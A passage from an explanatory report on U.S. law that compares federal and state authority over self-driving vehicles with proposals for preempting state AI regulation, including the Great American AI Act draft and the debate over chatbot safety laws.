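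Brooks (2026) opposed the whole direction of the draft, expressing "grave concerns about the broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" in written testimony. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts called the draft important but wanted more data first, especially on cars that stop unexpectedly and block first responders, as some of Waymo's had done during a blackout in San Francisco.

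Other parts of the bill would help manufacturers directly. One would bar NHTSA from requiring a steering wheel, pedals or similar equipment in a vehicle that only software will ever drive, as long as passengers can tell it to stop safely and can then get out. Under that rule, Zoox would not have needed most of its exemption.

### Where the bills stand

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026) lists the SELF DRIVE Act and 11 other bills for February 10. Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida drafted a replacement for the bill's full text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*. The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, according to the tracker Congress Docket. It approved several of the other bills by voice vote that day.

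A one-vote margin is a poor start for a bill that would also have to get through the Senate, and the full House Energy and Commerce Committee left it out when it took up vehicle safety in May. The committee instead approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, in a session described in its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). According to Covington's summary, that act would require NHTSA to review its safety standards every four years and decide on exemption requests within one year. It has no major provisions on automated vehicles, which may be why it passed the committee so easily.

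Legislation on automated trucks got further. On May 22 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill that includes a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains the framework's terms, although only the committee, not the full House, had passed the bill. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks perform at least as safely as trucks with human drivers. This test is more demanding than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable risk" test because it compares the software with a human driver. School buses and vehicles carrying placarded hazardous materials would still need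 a human aboard.

The framework began as a separate bill by Representative Vince Fong of California, according to his office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reports that Fong's earlier version would have preempted state laws that require a driver in a commercial vehicle. Peters and colleagues read the committee's version as extending existing federal preemption on commercial vehicle safety to automated trucks.

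Agreement was probably easier on trucks because the federal government already regulates truck drivers, including the hours they work. Extending those rules to software takes less authority from the states than a federal law on passenger cars would. For example, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration would count time a person spends remotely monitoring an automated truck as driving time.

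None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Congress extended the existing transportation law only to December 11, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). The full House had neither debated nor voted on BUILD America 250 by November 6, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought it unlikely to do so before the new Congress. Bills that have not passed by then expire. Democrats will control the House from January, and Rick Larsen, who is in line to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act's text. The SELF DRIVE Act is in a weaker position because its committee had failed to reach bipartisan agreement on it by June, and the Senate was reportedly working on its own bill for both cars and trucks.

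## Applying the division to AI models and their uses

Some proposals for regulating AI would divide authority much as American car law does. The federal government, which sets vehicle standards, would regulate model development, meaning training, modifying and evaluating a model before its release. States, which write traffic laws and license drivers, would regulate deployment and use, including the products companies build on a model and what people do with them.

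Developers release an AI model with much the same properties in every state, as carmakers do with cars. But a chatbot generates its own replies, which makes it more like a self-driving car than one driven by a person. A state that regulates those replies is regulating something the developer shaped in training, so the disputes over self-driving cars are likely to recur with AI models.

### Who makes the comparison

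Few writers who mention cars in this debate use the division between vehicle and driver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came closest in an early 2026 op-ed for Fox News. He wants one national standard for the most powerful AI systems, with states responsible for consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Lehane cites car safety as a field where federal standards prevent harm and lawsuits come second.

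Lehane's comparison with car regulation leaves out driver's licenses and traffic law, the half that would explain what states do. It also makes car regulation sound stricter than it is. Lehane writes that the government requires "rigorous testing" before cars reach the road, but manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA mostly tests them after they go on sale.

In an R Street article, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw a lesson from the failure of the 2017 self-driving bills. They count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals and warn that a seemingly minor state law can steer AI development for the whole country. They want Congress to stop states from regulating development, though they would welcome state programs on AI literacy. They define development to include training, evaluating and "launching" leading models. California controls robotaxis mainly through the permits it requires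 for launch, so their division would give states less power over AI than they now have over self-driving cars.

Their main argument is that delay leads to more deaths. This is a serious argument for cars because human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, and a safer replacement would prevent some of those deaths. Other uses of AI often lack such a clear baseline.

In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) drew on the same history to predict that states would drive AI policy while Congress was gridlocked. They reviewed state laws on autonomous vehicles from 2010 to 2023 and found that 18 states had authorized testing on public roads but only five had addressed the privacy of vehicle data. They hoped that states would learn from one another's experiments, but they also saw a problem with such varied rules. Tesla, for example, had switched off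 radar sensors in cars it had already sold. Such a change could make a car violate one state's rules on detecting obstacles while it remained legal in a neighboring state. They conceded that such a complicated technology "may thus require unified federal standards."

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) also separate development from deployment, but they base the division on economics and expertise rather than on a comparison of models to vehicles. Training a model costs a great deal up front, and the developer then sells much the same product nationwide, so differing state rules would be wasteful. The federal government also knows more about national security risks, while states know more about local housing and insurance markets. They list the deployment of self-driving cars among the uses that suit state regulation.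 They call the division "one natural place to start" and expect Congress to revise it.

They also describe a federal law on car emissions that allowed for stricter rules in one state. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the 1960s. Manufacturers asked for a national standard once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek a waiver.

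*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) favors a similar arrangement for AI, with federal minimum standards that states could exceed and waivers for states that want to experiment. Federal vehicle safety standards work differently, because section 30103(b) generally stops states from exceeding them. Hung mentions self-driving cars only in passing and relies more on the Clean Air Act.

### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

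Congress's first major attempt at AI preemption treated development and use alike. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Supporters later cut it to five years and tied it to broadband grants, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

An ADS is an AI system, so the ban could have applied to state laws on self-driving cars. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, saw that as a benefit. He told a House hearing that the ban would allow more self-driving vehicles onto the roads, according to Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Cars Seen Benefiting From AI Rule Pause in Tax Bill* (2025). In *AI Federalism* (2025), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock argued that preemption should be only as broad as the federal policy it accompanies. If Congress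 adopts safety rules for the most advanced models, he wrote, it might preempt state laws with the same purpose, but it would make less sense to preempt state self-driving laws too.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, to bar states from regulating AI development and to preempt other state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objected that the framework would place obligations on developers only in the area of child safety.

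In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which offered more in return for preemption. It would regulate the most capable models, called frontier models, which it identifies mainly by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

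In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft's definitions determine how much that covers:

- A model is the set of parameter values, or weights, that a system learns from data.
- Development is what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough to deploy.
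- To deploy a model is to make it available for use, copying or combination with other software.

The draft exempts laws of general applicability. It also exempts state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including offering and using products that contain one.

The draft writes the line between development and use into legislative text more clearly than the moratorium or the White House framework did. It would almost certainly displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers, from which it borrows many of its requirements. The disagreement is about how much other state law it would displace.

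### A chatbot and a suicidal user

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, to have protocols for suicidal users and protections for minors. The law regulates a product already on offer, so the exception for deployment appears to cover it.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, is less sure. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have no direct precedent, and he expects them to look at what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law prevented the state from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court found that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." Bullock argues that, by the same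 reasoning, courts would probably find a chatbot law preempted if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train the model. He is unsure whether laws like Idaho's would survive.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, in the newsletter *Out of Control*, replied that Bullock had repeatedly written "AI development" where the draft refers to AI *model* development. Far more companies build products on models than train them. It also argued that a chatbot operator can comply with Idaho's law through product design, for example by adding a classifier that detects talk of suicide, filtering the replies, routing the user to a crisis service or having a person review the conversation. Many operators use another company's model and couldn't retrain it anyway.

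The missing word does matter for some of Bullock's other examples. He says the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The newsletter points out that this law regulates systems, and that Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. But restoring the word doesn't resolve Bullock's concern about training, because the draft expressly counts fine-tuning a model as development.

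The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further than Bullock. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, ARI argues that "all core safety work" happens in development. It considers a ban on chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm a development rule "by definition," because it believes companies can comply only by training the model differently. That claim is too strong, since filters can block some harmful replies regardless of how the model was trained.

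Whether an operator must change the model can depend on how the state words its rule. If the rule requires a chatbot to show a crisis line's number whenever a user mentions suicide, the operator can probably comply without changing the model. A rule that the chatbot must never encourage self-harm, however long or indirect the conversation, is much harder to meet with a filter. Under Bullock's test, a court would have to decide whether filters were good enough to make retraining unnecessary. The answer could change as filters improve, so a state law that is invalid one year might be valid a few years later.

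The draft's definitions add another difficulty. If a model is its weights, retraining a chatbot already in use arguably creates a new model that the company has not yet deployed. Even a repair after release would then count as development, and a state that ordered one would be acting in an area assigned to the federal government.

Texas's school-bus law raises a similar problem. To make its cars stop reliably for school buses, Waymo needed to change their software, which is part of the vehicle. The company could also have kept its cars off the road while children were boarding, as Austin's school district asked, without changing how they drove. Texas could enforce its law whichever remedy Waymo chose, because no federal standard covers how an ADS responds to a school bus. On Bullock's reading of the AI draft, the state's power could depend on which remedies were realistic.

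The bus law is also a general traffic rule that Texas applied to software. A state can't do the same for conversations about suicide, because American law does not usually require ordinary people to respond well when someone confides in them. The state has to write a rule specifically for chatbots, and an exemption for general laws would not cover it.

### Standards, lawsuits and licenses

Section 30103(b) displaces a state standard only where a matching federal one is in force, but the AI draft has no such requirement. Its preemption clause covers the development of any model, while its main safety duties apply only to frontier models from developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A state could therefore lose its power to regulate how a company trains a smaller model, even if those federal duties did not apply to the company. The 2017 self-driving bills had the same weakness.

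Congress can choose to leave a subject unregulated. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services while cutting back federal regulation of them. Bullock accepted this example in 2025 because Congress had made a specific decision about a well-understood subject. But Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually set a federal rule when it preempted state law on a technology. Bullock considers the AI draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but expects the current version to do more harm than good. He would support it with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

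The preemption would at least expire after three years, whereas section 30103(b) has no expiration date. Even three years may be a long time for AI. Bullock noted in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier.

The federal duties also differ from a vehicle standard. A crash test has a measurable result, but a developer would write its own framework for catastrophic risk, much as a manufacturer would write its own safety case under the SELF DRIVE Act. The AI draft provides a stronger check, because licensed auditors would regularly assess the developer's work, but it is weaker on getting problems fixed. Bullock points out that a developer may not have to act on an auditor's advice after hiring the auditor and handing over its records. NHTSA can require a recall when it finds a dangerous defect, but the draft gives the federal AI regulator no equally clear power to demand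 a repair.

Most lawsuits against AI companies would survive, at least on paper, because the draft exempts general laws, including negligence and product liability, from preemption. The White House framework would also preserve these laws, but it would stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully, a general protection that has no equivalent in car law.

Plaintiffs also face obstacles other than preemption. Just Security reports that in pending suits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers argue that a chatbot is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. Nobody disputes that a car is a product, so preserving general liability law may help someone harmed by a chatbot less than the savings clause helps someone hurt in a crash.

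The driver's license is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to AI. A chatbot's "driver" could be the user, the operator or the model. Idaho puts duties on operators but does not require the chatbot to pass a test first. California's robotaxi permits and the licenses that states require of therapists would be closer to a driver's license.

The federal government has come closer to licensing AI than the states have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this "a de facto licensing regime." This reverses the arrangement for vehicle safety, where states license drivers and manufacturers certify their own cars without waiting for NHTSA's approval.

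### Federal proposals in December 2026

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the Great American AI Act within days of its release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By December 4, three other proposals led the debate in Congress, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

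A revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, who had accepted broad preemption in June, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

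These proposals are closer to Hung's federal minimum than to section 30103(b). A developer would have to meet federal requirements and could still face stricter rules in California.

Preemption still has support in the industry. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would override some state laws, and Politico published it in October. After criticism from safety advocates, the company said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).
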